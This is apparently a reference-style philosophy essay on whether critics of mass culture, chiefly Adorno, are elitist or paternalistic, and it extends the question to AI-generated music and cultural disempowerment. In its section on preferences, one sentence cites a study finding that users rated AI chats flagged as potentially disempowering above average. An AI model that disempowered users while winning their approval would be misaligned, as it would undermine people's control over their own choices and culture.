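# The elitism and paternalism objection to critiques of mass culture and to AI cultural disempowerment

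## What the elitism and paternalism objection says

The elitism and paternalism objection is a reply to people who criticise popular culture on behalf of the public that enjoys it. These critics hold that a film or a song can please its audience without doing them any good. Objectors answer that the critics present their own taste as other people's interests, would overrule people's own choices, and let no evidence count against them. The best-known target is the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who wrote about film, popular music and television in the mid-twentieth century. More recently, some researchers have argued that artificial intelligence could take control of culture away from humans while people go on enjoying it, and people who like AI-made culture can raise the same objection.

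A listener might spend three hours a day streaming songs made entirely by AI. She rates them highly and, when asked, says she wants nothing else. A critic says the music fails her, meaning that she would be better off with something else. Her contentment doesn't change his mind, and his objection isn't about the quality of the recordings or the price of the service.

The listener is hypothetical and probably unusual. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (July 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but had found 85% of the streams of AI music to be fraudulent. Most of the apparent audience for this music therefore doesn't exist, though real people do play some of it, often without knowing it.

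### Where the criticism comes from

Adorno (1903–1969) grew up in Frankfurt, the son of a wealthy wine merchant and an accomplished singer, and studied composition in Vienna with Alban Berg. The Nazis expelled him from his university post after two years of teaching. He spent his exile in Oxford, New York and southern California, where he and Max Horkheimer wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and returned to Frankfurt in 1949. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno* describes a comfortable, highly cultured childhood, which makes him easy to call an elitist. It also describes him as the most prominent challenger in the 1960s to the philosophy of science of Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation. People who ask what would have proved Adorno wrong are therefore drawing on a view of knowledge that he disputed.

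Adorno and Horkheimer coined the term "culture industry" for commercially planned culture made for mass consumption. In his late essay *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, Adorno (2005) explains that their drafts had used "mass culture", which they dropped because it suggested a culture that arises from the people themselves, a modern folk art. They meant goods that firms tailor to a mass public, make more or less to a plan, and use to shape the demand they claim to serve. The customer of the culture industry is, on this account, "not its subject but its object". Adorno warned against taking "industry" too literally. He meant the sameness of the products (one Western is much like the next) and the efficiency of their distribution, and he thought that individual ways of working survived even in the film studios. A generator that produces finished songs industrialises that work too, so the word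 fits those songs better than it fitted much of what he wrote about.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor Adorno (1903—1969)* distinguishes two parts of the thesis. Few people deny the first, that large firms make entertainment for profit. The second part is psychological and more controversial. It claims that steady exposure to these firms' products keeps people from developing a critical awareness of the conditions they live under. Only this second part requires that people's enjoyment not count as evidence against it.

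The current claim about AI centres on a different concern, usually called cultural disempowerment, in which people lose influence over which beliefs, practices, values and works others make, spread and keep. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could come to replace people in making, spreading and selecting culture, which would leave them "far less able to steer" how it develops, though the milder versions of this outcome are "not obviously bad". *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) adds that people may never feel that they have lost anything, because culture shapes the wants by which they judge it.

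One criticism of AI-made culture, the welfare claim, is that it is bad for the people who consume it. Another, the influence claim, is that people are losing the power to steer culture, whether or not they enjoy it. Either claim could be true without the other. AI-made songs might only benefit listeners even as those listeners lose their say over what music exists, or the songs might be bad for them while human musicians and audiences still control music. The welfare claim more closely resembles the old complaint about mass culture.

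### Three charges against the critic

The elitism charge is that a critic presents the taste of a privileged group as a standard binding on everyone. The listener's friends might defend her by asking what entitles the critic to judge the songs she likes. Perhaps he trained at a conservatoire, or would like the same songs more if he believed that an obscure band in Berlin had recorded them.

How much a charge of snobbery damages the critic's case depends on the kind of snobbery. Patridge (2023), in *Aesthetic Snobbery*, sorts the philosophical literature into four kinds. Class snobbery and "social contagion" snobbery lead to judgements that are false or unjustified, and contextual snobbery leads to judgements that don't fit. The attitudinal snob has the wrong attitude towards his own judgement, but the judgement itself may be sound. A critic who prides himself on hearing what the listener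 cannot hear may therefore still be right. Even an unjustified judgement can be true, so if he marks the songs down because he associates them with people poorer than himself, he has given nobody a reason to believe him, but the songs may still be bad.

The charge also requires that the taste belong to a privileged group, and with AI music that group is hard to find. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 54% of 9,000 people polled in eight countries expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic-sounding music to streaming platforms. A suspicion that widespread is not confined to an elite, though a majority can also be prejudiced.

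The friends might not care who the critic is and object instead to what he would do. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good, and here the question is by what right he would do it. Gerald Dworkin's analysis, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions, and an act must meet all of them:

- it interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
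- the actor does it without that person's consent;
- the actor does it only because he believes that it will improve her welfare, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

An essay arguing that the songs are worthless does not interfere with anything. The listener can read it or leave it, and play the next song either way. Dworkin takes the same view of a warning label on a packet of cigarettes, and a label that marks a track as AI-generated looks no different. (Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who defend what they call libertarian paternalism, use the word more loosely and would count some such labels. Dworkin's comment is that "benevolence" would do just as well for what they mean.)

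If the critic ran the streaming service and quietly removed the songs from her recommendations for the good of her ear, he would meet every condition for paternalism. He could not defend himself by saying she never objected, because she would not have known. If he removed them to protect working musicians' incomes, he would still be interfering, perhaps wrongly, but he would not be acting paternalistically. Actual services can mix these motives. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations, and its chief executive, in a statement printed by Paste Magazine, speaks both of safeguarding artists' rights and of keeping the focus on "music that fans actually love". Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strong a word in his third condition because motives can be mixed in this way.

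The kind of mistake the critic thinks the listener is making also matters. In Dworkin's terms, a weak paternalist interferes only when people choose means that defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist also interferes when he thinks their ends are mistaken. If the listener believes she is following a real singer's life from song to song, she is making a factual error, which a label would correct without interference. But only strong paternalism would justify taking the music away from a listener who knows what it is and loves it.

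Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it stems from distrust of her agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on decisions that are hers to make. This might describe a brother who brings up his sister's playlist at every dinner because he doubts that she can think the matter through alone, but it hardly describes a published review. Bondy (2024), replying to Tsai in *Philosophy and Rhetoric*, holds that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is so only in the narrower sense that it interferes with a person's inquiry to improve what she comes to believe. On either view, there is little reason to call a critic paternalistic for writing to strangers and forbidding nothing.

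The friends can also fairly ask the critic what would prove him wrong, since a claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. If the listener says she is happy, he answers that the music has trained her to be, and if she says she is getting bored, he answers that the truth is finally coming out. If he would take any reply of hers as confirmation, his confidence must rest on something else, and he ought to say what it is.

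Adorno left himself open to this criticism. He conceded that research had not produced an "airtight case" for the harm done by particular products of the culture industry. He thought an imaginative experiment could make that case, but wrote that we could assume the harm without hesitation anyway. He named no result that would have led him to give up the claim.

Each of these complaints can hold without the others. A critic who grew up on the same songs as the listener, and would never restrict them, might still treat everything she says as a symptom. His claim is unfalsifiable, but he is neither an elitist nor a paternalist. A health official with no views on music might cap her listening hours for her own good, based on a trial for which he had announced beforehand what result would change his mind. He is a paternalist, but his claim is falsifiable. An elitist could make a testable bet that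 after a month with a wider library she won't go back to her old playlist, pay up if she does, and leave her alone throughout.

Answering one complaint does not answer the others. If the critic says "I would never ban anything," he has a good reply to the friend who worries about paternalism, but he hasn't addressed the other friends' doubts about his standing or his evidence. Similarly, the friends may show that he is a snob without settling the question about the music. An unfalsifiable claim may also be true, even if nobody can find out whether it is.

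### What the listener wants

The friends will say that the critic ignores what the listener wants. He may reply that he is talking about what she wants. Both sides can be sincere, because "what she wants" has several meanings.

Her revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from what she chose when she had alternatives. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 as a way to infer people's wants from their purchases. Listening to AI songs for three hours a day, on a service with millions of other tracks, is good evidence that she wants them. The evidence would be weaker if the app played one song after another and she never touched the screen. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when someone asks. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse wanting after informed thought.

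What people say about AI-generated music does differ from what they play. Wendel reports that 74% of streaming users in the Deezer poll thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% arrived with at least one such track. This comparison calls for some caution because the two groups are different people, a single track was enough to count, and Deezer promotes itself on its labelling. If the groups were alike, however, at least 31% of listeners would have an AI-generated track while believing they had none. Meanwhile, 41% of the streaming users in the poll said they would like to filter such music out. If one of them unknowingly plays an AI song every morning, she shows that she likes how it sounds. Her listening doesn't show whether she wants music that no human made, because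 she didn't know she was making that choice.

The listener in the example does know, and her revealed and stated preferences agree, but her reflective preference is still open. Suppose she learns how the generator works, spends some weeks with music she had never tried, and thinks about what she wanted from songs. She may return to the same playlist with a clear conscience, or she may keep playing it and wish that she didn't, as many smokers do with cigarettes. Her approval at the time doesn't settle which. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, found above-average thumbs-up rates for AI chats flagged as potentially disempowering.

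Nobody can observe reflective preferences directly. Dworkin quotes a definition of libertarian paternalism that refers to the choices a person would make "under idealised conditions", and somebody has to decide which conditions are ideal. A critic who thinks ideal conditions include several years of musical training will probably conclude that the listener would choose Alban Berg, but his prediction about her preferences would then reflect his own taste.

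Adorno's phrase "real interests" can reach further still. It can mean what a person would want under better conditions, in which case the listener's own later verdict, once she has had time and alternatives, is evidence of what her real interests are. It can also mean what is good for her whether or not she would ever want it. She could then reflect for a year, endorse every hour she had spent on the songs, and still be wrong. The critic should tell her which he means, because she could hope to change his mind only if he means the first.

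## Adorno's argument that enjoyment is not evidence

Adorno's case for discounting what listeners enjoy begins with how firms write and sell commercial songs. He made most of it in two essays. The first was "On the Fetish Character in Music and the Regression of Listening" (1938), which appears in English in his book *The Culture Industry* (1991). The second was *On Popular Music* (1941), written with the assistance of George Simpson. Adorno had moved to New York in February 1938 for a part-time post in the music division of the Princeton Radio Research Project, as Richard Leppert recounts in his introduction to Adorno's *Essays on Music*. According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, one of his main disagreements with the other researchers there was about whether listeners' reactions were spontaneous.

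### Songs with interchangeable parts

Adorno starts from the claim that hit songs are standardized, meaning their framework is settled before anyone writes the particular song. The chorus has thirty-two bars, the tune stays within an octave and one note, and the song belongs to a stock type such as the mother song or the lament for a lost girl. Each section begins and ends with the usual harmonies, whatever the composer tries in between.

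Adorno thinks that the parts of such songs are interchangeable. You could replace the opening of one chorus with that of countless others and the song would make as much sense, because the listener supplies the framework herself. He thinks this is impossible in Beethoven. In the introduction to the Seventh Symphony, for example, the second theme gets its character from its contrast with the first and would be insignificant on its own.

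Adorno does not object to hit songs because they are too simple. He points out that most of Haydn's melodies are easier to follow than "Deep Purple", a hit of the time, and that commercial songwriters used more chords than the Viennese classical composers did. He also accepts that bad serious music can be as mechanical as any hit.

Minuets and scherzos also follow set dance patterns, which is an obvious objection to Adorno's argument. He answers it with the scherzo of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which keeps the outline of a minuet but rescores the opening when it returns, so that it sounds like a shadow of itself. The whole movement also builds tension towards the finale. This shows that a set form need not have interchangeable parts. But Adorno doesn't analyze any hits of 1941 as closely as he analyzes Beethoven, which he would need to do to show that their parts were interchangeable.

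Adorno argues that standardization changes how people listen. "The composition hears for the listener", he writes. Because listeners already know the scheme, they hear an odd chord as a decorated version of the ordinary one and can follow it without effort.

Car makers standardize their products to save money, but a song that broke the pattern would cost no more to write, so Adorno gives a historical explanation instead. When songs still competed fairly openly, the successful ones attracted hundreds of imitations, and the imitated features became rules. A few large firms then refused to promote songs that broke these rules. Adorno grants that the public may originally have wanted these features, so an opponent could say that the industry still caters to a freely formed taste. He would have to reply that listeners have since had little chance to find out whether they would prefer something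 else.

### Variety on a fixed scheme

Adorno thinks that listeners would resist this sameness if they noticed it. He uses "pseudo-individualization" to mean the surface variation that hides it and makes buying a standardized product feel like free choice. Fans in 1941 took sides between "swing" and "sweet" music, and could quickly tell Benny Goodman's band from Guy Lombardo's. Adorno argues that the bands played fundamentally the same material and that the labels worked as trademarks. He compares popular music to a multiple-choice questionnaire, on which the listener ticks what she likes and crosses out the rest.

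If a fan picks Goodman over Lombardo, her choice reveals a preference for swing over sweet, but not a preference for either over music nobody has offered her. This is true of any choice from a limited set of options, and it doesn't depend on Adorno's further claim that the options are really the same. That claim is harder to defend, since fans could hear the differences and cared about them.

Jazz was the hard case for Adorno because improvising players seem to invent something on the spot, and people who enjoy that may be responding to the novelty he says hit songs lack. In his 1936 essay *On Jazz* (translated in 1989), he argues that improvisation only ornaments a fixed scheme. The improvised passages come at stereotyped places, last a set number of beats and paraphrase harmonies already fixed by the scheme. His clearest example is the "break", a short solo flourish before the main tune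 returns, which he later described as a disguised cadence, an ordinary harmonic close with decoration on top. He similarly argues that syncopation, the placing of accents off the beat, never threatens the regular beat because the bass drum keeps it going underneath.

Adorno did not deny that the players were skilled. "Tiger Rag" is an extremely simple composition, and bands loved to show off with it. A good arrangement could make a piece almost unrecognizable, but Adorno insisted that the old outline remained audible, and that the performer could struggle against his boredom without escaping it.

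Witkin (2000), in *Why did Adorno Hate Jazz*, explains that Adorno thought jazz lacked the normal development of music, in which each element grows out of, and needs, the one before it. He heard instead a series of decorations placed side by side over an unchanging base. He took this as an image of totalitarian control, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a drum beat.

Adorno still held this view in 1953, when he wrote another essay on jazz, known in English as "Perennial Fashion." He opens it by claiming that jazz technique had stayed essentially the same for some forty years. The music journalist Joachim-Ernst Berendt disputed Adorno's view in print that year. According to German History in Documents and Images, Berendt considered jazz the most original musical achievement of the century.

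Adorno's mistakes about jazz make him a less credible judge of it, but they don't necessarily refute his argument about enjoyment. He wrote in 1936 that the inventive "hot" pieces lacked mass appeal and that the public remembered only the simplest tunes. Berendt could be entirely right about improvisation, and the big sellers could still have won their audiences in the way Adorno describes next.

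### From repetition to liking

"Plugging" was the music trade's word for playing a song over and over until it became a hit. Adorno extends the word to all promotion of songs, styles and bandleaders. He thinks standardization makes plugging necessary, because the average hit is so like the others that a listener could pick it out only after many hearings, whereas she would probably recognize the Kundry motif in Wagner's *Parsifal* after hearing it once. He also thinks that if publishers, bands, radio stations and film studios work together, plugging can make a success of any song that is conventional and has at least one distinguishing feature.

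If he is right, listeners had little influence over which songs became hits, however much they enjoyed them. But his own essay on jazz contains a counterexample. "Capri", one of the biggest hits of the mid-1930s, reportedly came from a small producer after the larger ones had rejected it. Adorno attributed such accidents to a disorderly social system. He conceded that theory could list necessary conditions for a hit but not sufficient ones, and that one song may succeed while another that is formally alike does not. This doesn't fit well with his confidence in 1941. Perhaps chance explains why only one of the two succeeds, as he says, but listeners may also have heard something in it that he didn't.

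Repetition makes a song recognizable, and on Adorno's account the listener then mistakes the pleasure of recognizing it for a quality of the song. He divides the experience into five parts, using the song "Night and Day":

1. The listener has a vague sense of having heard the song somewhere.
2. She suddenly places it, as if someone had switched on the light in a dark room.
3. She puts the title to it, and feels that she has joined everyone else who knows the song.
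4. She notices that she knows it, and feels a small pride of ownership.
5. She credits the song with her satisfaction: "Damn it, 'Night and Day' is a good one!"

He warns that these parts are interwoven in practice and that any ordering of them is artificial. The argument depends most on the last part. The listener really is pleased, but she is wrong about why. In 1938 Adorno had put it more bluntly: "To like it is almost the same thing as to recognize it."

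He supports this mainly with the everyday observation that people won't put up with somebody playing the same song repeatedly on the piano but will happily hear it again and again on the radio while it is a hit. He infers that the backing of a powerful institution makes the difference. Announcers helped by introducing a record as "the latest smash hit", and the repetition then passed for proof of popularity. But there are other explanations. A full band on the radio may just be better than a neighbour at the piano. Adorno described his discussion of plugging as theoretical, and experiments would have to settle how much of people's liking comes from recognition.

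Adorno was also suspicious of concert audiences' enjoyment. In 1938 he complained that American orchestras kept playing the most familiar works because they were the most successful, which made them even more familiar, while Beethoven's Fourth Symphony was rarely performed. He thought that the man applauding the conductor Arturo Toscanini was really worshipping the money he had spent on his ticket, so a rich subscriber's enjoyment was no better as evidence than a shop assistant's.

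### Why asking listeners would not help

The entertainment industry defends itself by saying that it gives people what they want. Adorno calls this defence an ideology that suits those who profit from it, but he admits that nobody can completely deny it. He asks instead why people want the industry's songs.

Adorno explains what listeners want by the work they do. Someone who has spent the day on an assembly line or at an office machine wants relief from both boredom and effort. Anything really new would relieve the boredom, but it takes effort to follow, so she wants a song that is briefly stimulating and effortless. It soon bores her, and she wants another. On this view, the same economic system produces both the songs and the wants they satisfy, so the fact that they satisfy those wants is not evidence that the songs are good.

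The habit then sustains itself. Adorno calls this "regression of listening", meaning that adults' listening has stopped developing. They can no longer follow a whole piece with attention, and they reject music that would require them to, like children who insist on the one dish they have been served before. He doesn't mean that each listener returns to her own childhood, or that audiences used to be better. Millions of people were hearing music through the mass media for the first time, and he thought it wrong to compare them with past audiences.

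Adorno used an English brewery's billboard to illustrate how people adopt a demand that somebody else wrote for them. The billboard imitated the whitewashed brick walls of the slums, with clumsy chalk lettering that read "What we want is Watney's". He thought people took up popular songs in the same way.

In the 1938 essay, Adorno rejects the idea of asking people whether they like the music, and from that point he no longer treats enjoyment as evidence. He argues that listeners can answer only in terms the music business has taught them, so every answer fits that business in advance. A subtler interview would make things worse, he says, because listeners would sense the threat of exposure and retreat into the conventional reply.

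*Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* offers a more charitable reading of Adorno. By a spontaneous response to art, he meant an informed and attentive one, which is close to a reflective preference. He might then be objecting only that people answer questionnaires before they have listened properly. But he doesn't explain how to get this more considered answer from a listener, or say that he would accept it if she still liked the song.

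He also breaks his own rule. If listeners' answers can't confirm the theory, they shouldn't count as support when they agree with it. Yet the same essay cites tests in which some people asked how they should respond when a passage both pleased and displeased them, and Adorno suspects that others felt the same but didn't mention it. He treats reports of mixed feelings as revealing and reports of contentment as conditioned, and the only reason he gives for the difference is the theory itself.

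In a footnote to the 1941 essay, Adorno did suggest a test that wouldn't rely on what anyone said. Researchers could film "jitterbugs", the most fervent swing fans, and check whether they moved to the syncopations they claimed to be crazy about or only to the plain beat underneath. He would take moving only to the plain beat as a sign that their frenzy was partly an act. This is a real prediction but a narrow one, because a dancer can keep to the beat with her feet and still enjoy the trumpet part.

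### Seeing through it and wanting it anyway

By the end of the 1941 essay, Adorno was describing a listener more complicated than a dupe. The jitterbug decides to be enthusiastic. He can switch the frenzy on and off, mocks himself as he dances, and half suspects that something about his pleasure is phony. Adorno also noticed that fans soon ridiculed as "corny" the rhythms that had recently thrilled them. He took the ridicule for revenge on a liking that others had forced on them.

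In *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, Adorno extends this to the public at large. He writes that people want "a deception which is nonetheless transparent to them" if it brings them even fleeting gratification. They know what the product is for and approve of it with a kind of self-loathing, because they sense that life would be unbearable without such satisfactions.

This makes the critic's job harder. If people were deceived, he could explain how publishers turn a song into a hit and expect some to lose interest, but the explanation won't do much if they half know it already. Adorno expects them to resent it, because they are ashamed of their dependence and would rather be angry at the person who points it out. A listener who calls the critic a snob therefore fits the theory as well as one who agrees with him.

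Someone who plays AI-generated songs every night, knows how a company produces them and cheerfully calls them junk looks more like this listener than like a dupe. She also looks like someone who enjoys junk and isn't bothered by it. Adorno knew that fans called popular music good clean fun, and he thought they used the phrase to avoid an unwelcome thought, which may sometimes be true. To tell the two cases apart, we would want some sign of discontent besides her calling the songs junk, such as relief when the app stops working.

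The later view also weakens his case against asking people. He writes that consumers' doubts are "not particularly well-hidden". If so, a patient interviewer should be able to find them, and a failure to find them would be some evidence that they aren't there. Adorno saw some hope in the half-knowledge. He thought fans spent energy making themselves like what they were given, and might one day use that energy to free themselves.

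### What the premises support

Adorno believed that people's liking a song doesn't prove that the song has value. He also held the stronger view that their liking it is a symptom of harm. In 1938 he wrote that assent to hit songs belongs to "the same complex of symptoms" as faces with a voracious smile and wretched, tired eyes.

His premises give good support to the weak conclusion. Liking is evidence that a song is good only if people are more likely to like good songs than bad ones. Suppose that heavy promotion gets 80 listeners in 100 to like a song whatever its merits. The ratio that matters is then

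P(liking | good song) / P(liking | bad song) = 0.8 / 0.8 = 1,

and learning that someone likes the song tells us nothing about whether it is good. Standardization, plugging and recognition would all push the ratio towards 1, if they work as Adorno describes.

Promotion need not make enjoyment worthless as evidence. If it wins over 80 of every 100 listeners for a good song and 60 for a bad one, liking a song is still weak evidence that it is good. Someone who thought the song had an even chance of being good should raise that estimate only to about 57% on learning that a listener likes it. The unexpected success of "Capri" suggests that audiences kept some ability to tell good songs from bad. Adorno's argument also has little force against a song that a listener found for herself, without any promotion, and has played for twenty years.

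The same reasoning also counts against the strong conclusion. A symptom has to be more common among the sick than among the healthy. If promotion gets 80 listeners in 100 to like a song whether or not it harms them, their liking it is evidence of neither harm nor value. Adorno could answer that the harm lies in the process that produces the liking. But he would then have to show that people are worse off for having come to like something through repetition, and his account of plugging doesn't show this.

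His own analogy has the same gap. He compares the consumer of mass culture to a prisoner who loves his cell because he has nothing else to love. The prisoner's love is no evidence that the cell is good for him, but we know the cell is bad for him because the door is locked, regardless of how he feels about it. Adorno needs to identify a feature of popular music that similarly shows it is bad for listeners, whether or not they enjoy it.

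One candidate is that the pleasure isn't real. Adorno says in 1938 that entertainment music promises enjoyment only to deny it, and in the later essay that people cling to satisfactions "which are none at all". Without some such claim, the listener can accept the weak conclusion and reply that even if the song is worthless and she is wrong about why she likes it, she still had three pleasant minutes. His evidence is that people get bored with hits and later make fun of them, but this shows only that the pleasure didn't last. A joke also stops being funny after enough repetition, a comparison Adorno himself makes, but that doesn't mean the first laugh was fake.

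The other candidate is political. Adorno argues that sentimental music lets people weep over their unhappiness and so reconciles them to the conditions that cause it: "One who weeps does not resist any more than one who marches." In the later essay, he adds that the culture industry hinders the growth of independent people who judge and decide for themselves, and that democracy needs such people. J. M. Bernstein, in his introduction to *The Culture Industry*, writes that Adorno was asking whether this culture helps or blocks the way to a freer society, not attempting an objective sociology.

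If that is the harm, a contented listener is no counterexample, because Adorno would expect listeners to be content. His charge is coherent and may be true. But it concerns how years of listening affect people's judgement and willingness to resist, and neither the structure of a chorus nor people's enjoyment of it can establish that effect. Testing the charge would require comparing people who had listened a great deal with similar people who had not. Adorno had no such comparison, and he admitted that research had yet to prove the harm.

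## The charge that culture critics impose their own taste

Much of Adorno's case against hit songs depends on what he heard in them, and readers have to trust that he heard them correctly. The elitism charge undermines that trust. If he was only reporting what people raised on Beethoven dislike, other listeners have no reason to think less of their own records. Jazz is a good test of the charge because its defenders knew the music and answered him in detail.

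### Berendt's objections

In the autumn of 1953, the German journal *Merkur* printed Berendt's reply to "Perennial Fashion" together with Adorno's answer. The exchange appears in English as *Pro and contra Jazz* (Adorno and Berendt, 1953). Adorno had called the harmony and metre of jazz rudimentary. Berendt answered that modern jazz used the same relations between chords as Stravinsky and Hindemith, and that its players layered five or six rhythms, which European symphonic composers hardly ever did.

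Adorno had also complained that jazz bands may not change the basic beat during a piece. Berendt replied that Baroque composers followed the same rule, and that he had never found it limited Bach. He thought Adorno was judging jazz by the standards of Romantic music.

Adorno had an answer available. In an essay on Bach in his collection *Prisms*, he admires how a fugue takes a theme apart and builds a piece from its smallest elements. On this view, a steady beat does no harm if the music above it develops, and his real complaint about jazz is that nothing in it develops. He would need evidence from actual solos to support that claim.

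Berendt had better evidence about solos. Technical problems had sometimes forced Louis Armstrong in the 1920s and Charlie Parker in the 1940s to record a piece several times in one day, and record companies later released all the versions. According to Berendt, no player repeated himself for a single bar. He asked Adorno for one example of the "machine-like precision" with which bands supposedly planned their spontaneity.

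These recordings are strong evidence against the claim that the players had worked everything out beforehand. They are weaker evidence against Adorno's other claim, that even real improvisation follows a formula, because two solos can differ in every bar and still follow the same scheme. Berendt himself later allowed for some preparation. Witkin reports that Berendt cited the British trumpeter Humphrey Lyttelton's view that wholly unprepared invention is almost nonexistent in good jazz.

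Berendt's complaint about Adorno's method is harder to answer. Adorno mocked jazz fans for being unable to say in technical terms what moved them, but Berendt found few such terms in Adorno's own essay. Adorno supported his claim that little improvisation remained by citing what "any precocious American teenager" knows. Witkin notes that Adorno's writings on modern composers are full of analyses of particular works, while his jazz essays contain nothing comparable. This difference is what we would expect if Adorno was imposing his taste.

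Berendt also saw that Adorno had an interpretation ready for whatever a jazz musician did. If the music expressed freedom, Adorno called it a gesture of rebellion. If it expressed fitting in, he called it blind obedience. If it expressed both, he brought in the sadomasochist, who rebels against his father while secretly admiring him.

But Berendt wasn't defending popular taste. He insisted that jazz had always been "music by the few for the few" and objected to Adorno's judging it by the criteria of pop. The British historian Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist who also wrote on jazz, similarly said that Adorno had written "some of the stupidest pages ever written about jazz". Yet by Witkin's account, Hobsbawm was remarkably close to Adorno on pop, where he saw a succession of young men with gleaming teeth who were hard to tell apart. Berendt and Hobsbawm both drew a line between serious and worthless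 music and put jazz on the serious side, so neither was defending the taste of a shop assistant who liked Guy Lombardo.

### Which music he meant

One defense of Adorno is that the "jazz" in these essays was the commercial dance music of Weimar Germany. The musicologist J. Bradford Robinson, whom the wiki page *Adorno's critique of jazz* quotes at length, makes this argument. He adds that Adorno couldn't have known he was attacking a German product, because of the way American music had reached the country.

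Witkin finds this hard to believe. Adorno wrote "On Jazz" in Oxford. According to Evelyn Wilcock's research, swing could be heard there from punts on the river, and a department store played "Mood Indigo" and "Tiger Rag" during morning coffee. He then spent years in the United States. But Adorno later admitted, in a preface to his collected musical writings, that he had known little about the specifically American features of jazz when he wrote the early essays, and that he had jumped to psychological conclusions.

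Robinson's defence may therefore work for the 1930s. It doesn't work for "Perennial Fashion", in which Adorno wrote confidently about America after living there for about a decade. The defence also limits what his criticism shows, because if his subject was German dance bands, he had shown nothing about Armstrong.

In the 1953 essay, Adorno claimed that even the bands that really improvised had only popular songs to work with. The philosopher Theodore Gracyk, whose criticisms Witkin summarizes, shows that this was false. Armstrong's "Potato Head Blues" uses neither the twelve-bar blues nor the thirty-two-bar song form, and his "Weather Bird" (1928) comes from a sixteen-bar tune by King Oliver. Armstrong had recorded both before Adorno published his first essay on jazz. Gracyk also cites Miles Davis's *Kind of Blue* (1959) and Ornette Coleman's *Free Jazz* (1960), on which up to eight musicians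 improvise together for thirty-six minutes. These albums came too late to refute a description of jazz in 1953, but they do refute the idea that jazz was static by nature.

Witkin explains Adorno's hostility by his demand for development in all music, which Adorno linked to the way free individuals would shape a good society. Adorno also faulted Stravinsky, Wagner and even some of the work of Schoenberg, whom he revered, by this standard, so he didn't simply dislike whatever was popular. But applying a standard consistently doesn't give a critic the right to impose it on everyone else. Gracyk objects that Adorno never learned to listen to jazz as music that players make while performing it, which leaves open whether jazz met his demand in a way he couldn't hear.

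### The Black origins of jazz

Adorno wrote inconsistently about the Black origins of jazz, though critics often say that he denied them. In 1936 he claimed that a Black musician's skin worked as a colour effect, much like the silver of the saxophone. In a 1942 encyclopedia entry, which *Adorno's critique of jazz* reprints, he traced the style partly to spirituals and blues, and credited the critic Winthrop Sargeant with establishing its Black origins in detail. In 1953 he accepted that jazz had African elements but denied that they made much difference, since he thought a strict scheme had tamed everything unruly in it from the start.

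Berendt accused Adorno of attributing a taste for obedience to people whom whites had enslaved. Berendt's defence of them was condescending too, since the authority he cited was "anyone who has ever had a black servant". Adorno replied that it was grotesque to protect Black people from his supposed white arrogance when Hitler had driven him out. He had also co-written *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), a well-known study of prejudice. He thought jazz turned the humiliations of slavery into entertainment, and said he wanted to protect Black people from this.

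His record is good evidence about his motives, but someone who hates prejudice can still misjudge the music. His reply also shows how a critic imposes his taste. He declares what jazz does to Black musicians, and he tells white fans that their longing for freedom is sincere but that jazz misdirects it, perhaps because their musical education is so bad.

Fumi Okiji, in *Jazz As Critique* (2018), makes a more searching criticism by applying Adorno's own ideal to the music he rejected. She describes a concert that Charles Mingus's sextet gave at Cornell University in 1964. In the middle of a solo, the pianist Jaki Byard plays a short blues phrase and hurries on. Mingus repeats it note for note, and Eric Dolphy's bass clarinet and Clifford Jordan's saxophone take it up, until the other players are answering with huffs and squeals. The players cooperate without giving up their differences, and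 Okiji thinks this closely resembles the way of living together that Adorno found in the best European music. She argues that Black musicians live with a gap between their actual lives and what society takes them to be, and that their music is therefore inevitably a critical reflection on that society.

*Jazz as a credo*, a review of Okiji's book in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, explains that Okiji thinks Adorno's gravest error was refusing to place jazz in the history of slavery and Black life in North America. She also treats the poverty he complained of in jazz as a strength, because the bare form of the twelve-bar blues lets players adapt it endlessly.

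Adorno couldn't dismiss this as a difference of taste. He would have to explain why a phrase that changes as it passes from Byard to Mingus to Dolphy isn't the kind of development he asked for. James Buhler offers a partial defence. Okiji reports that he thinks Adorno saw the critical potential of African American music but believed the industry absorbed it too easily. But in "Perennial Fashion" Adorno denies that businessmen corrupted jazz from outside: "jazz takes care of this all by itself."

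### Different publics, different standards

The American sociologist Herbert Gans defended the people whom Berendt and Hobsbawm left out. In *Popular Culture and High Culture* (1974), he asked who is to judge a television drama against Shakespeare, and by what standards. He divided the public into "taste publics". *Culture, Low and High* summarizes his definition of a taste culture as the range of arts, entertainment, information and consumer goods available to one of these publics. There are at least five taste cultures, and Thompson (2022), in *Herbert J. Gans*, lists high, upper-middle, lower-middle, low and "quasi-folk low" culture among them. People's choices depend heavily on schooling, so graduates of elite universities still choose very differently from people who stopped at high school.

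On this account, a professor who faults a police series for lacking the ambiguity of a modern novel is judging it by standards its viewers don't use. Gans concluded that people have a right to the culture they prefer. Thompson adds that Gans considered all the taste cultures equal in worth, but the right doesn't depend on that, and Gans takes a more careful position in his book. He allows that the higher cultures may be better in the abstract, but holds that low culture is as valid for people with little schooling as high culture is for the well educated.

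Adorno could accept much of this. "Perennial Fashion" condemns the sorting of radio programmes into lowbrow, middlebrow and highbrow, and calls education a traditional privilege of the few. He would have asked who decided what was "available" to each public. Gans thought low culture belonged to the public that chose it, while Adorno thought it belonged to the firms that sold it. Adorno's preferred term, "culture industry" rather than "mass culture", let him deny that he was judging anything the people had made.

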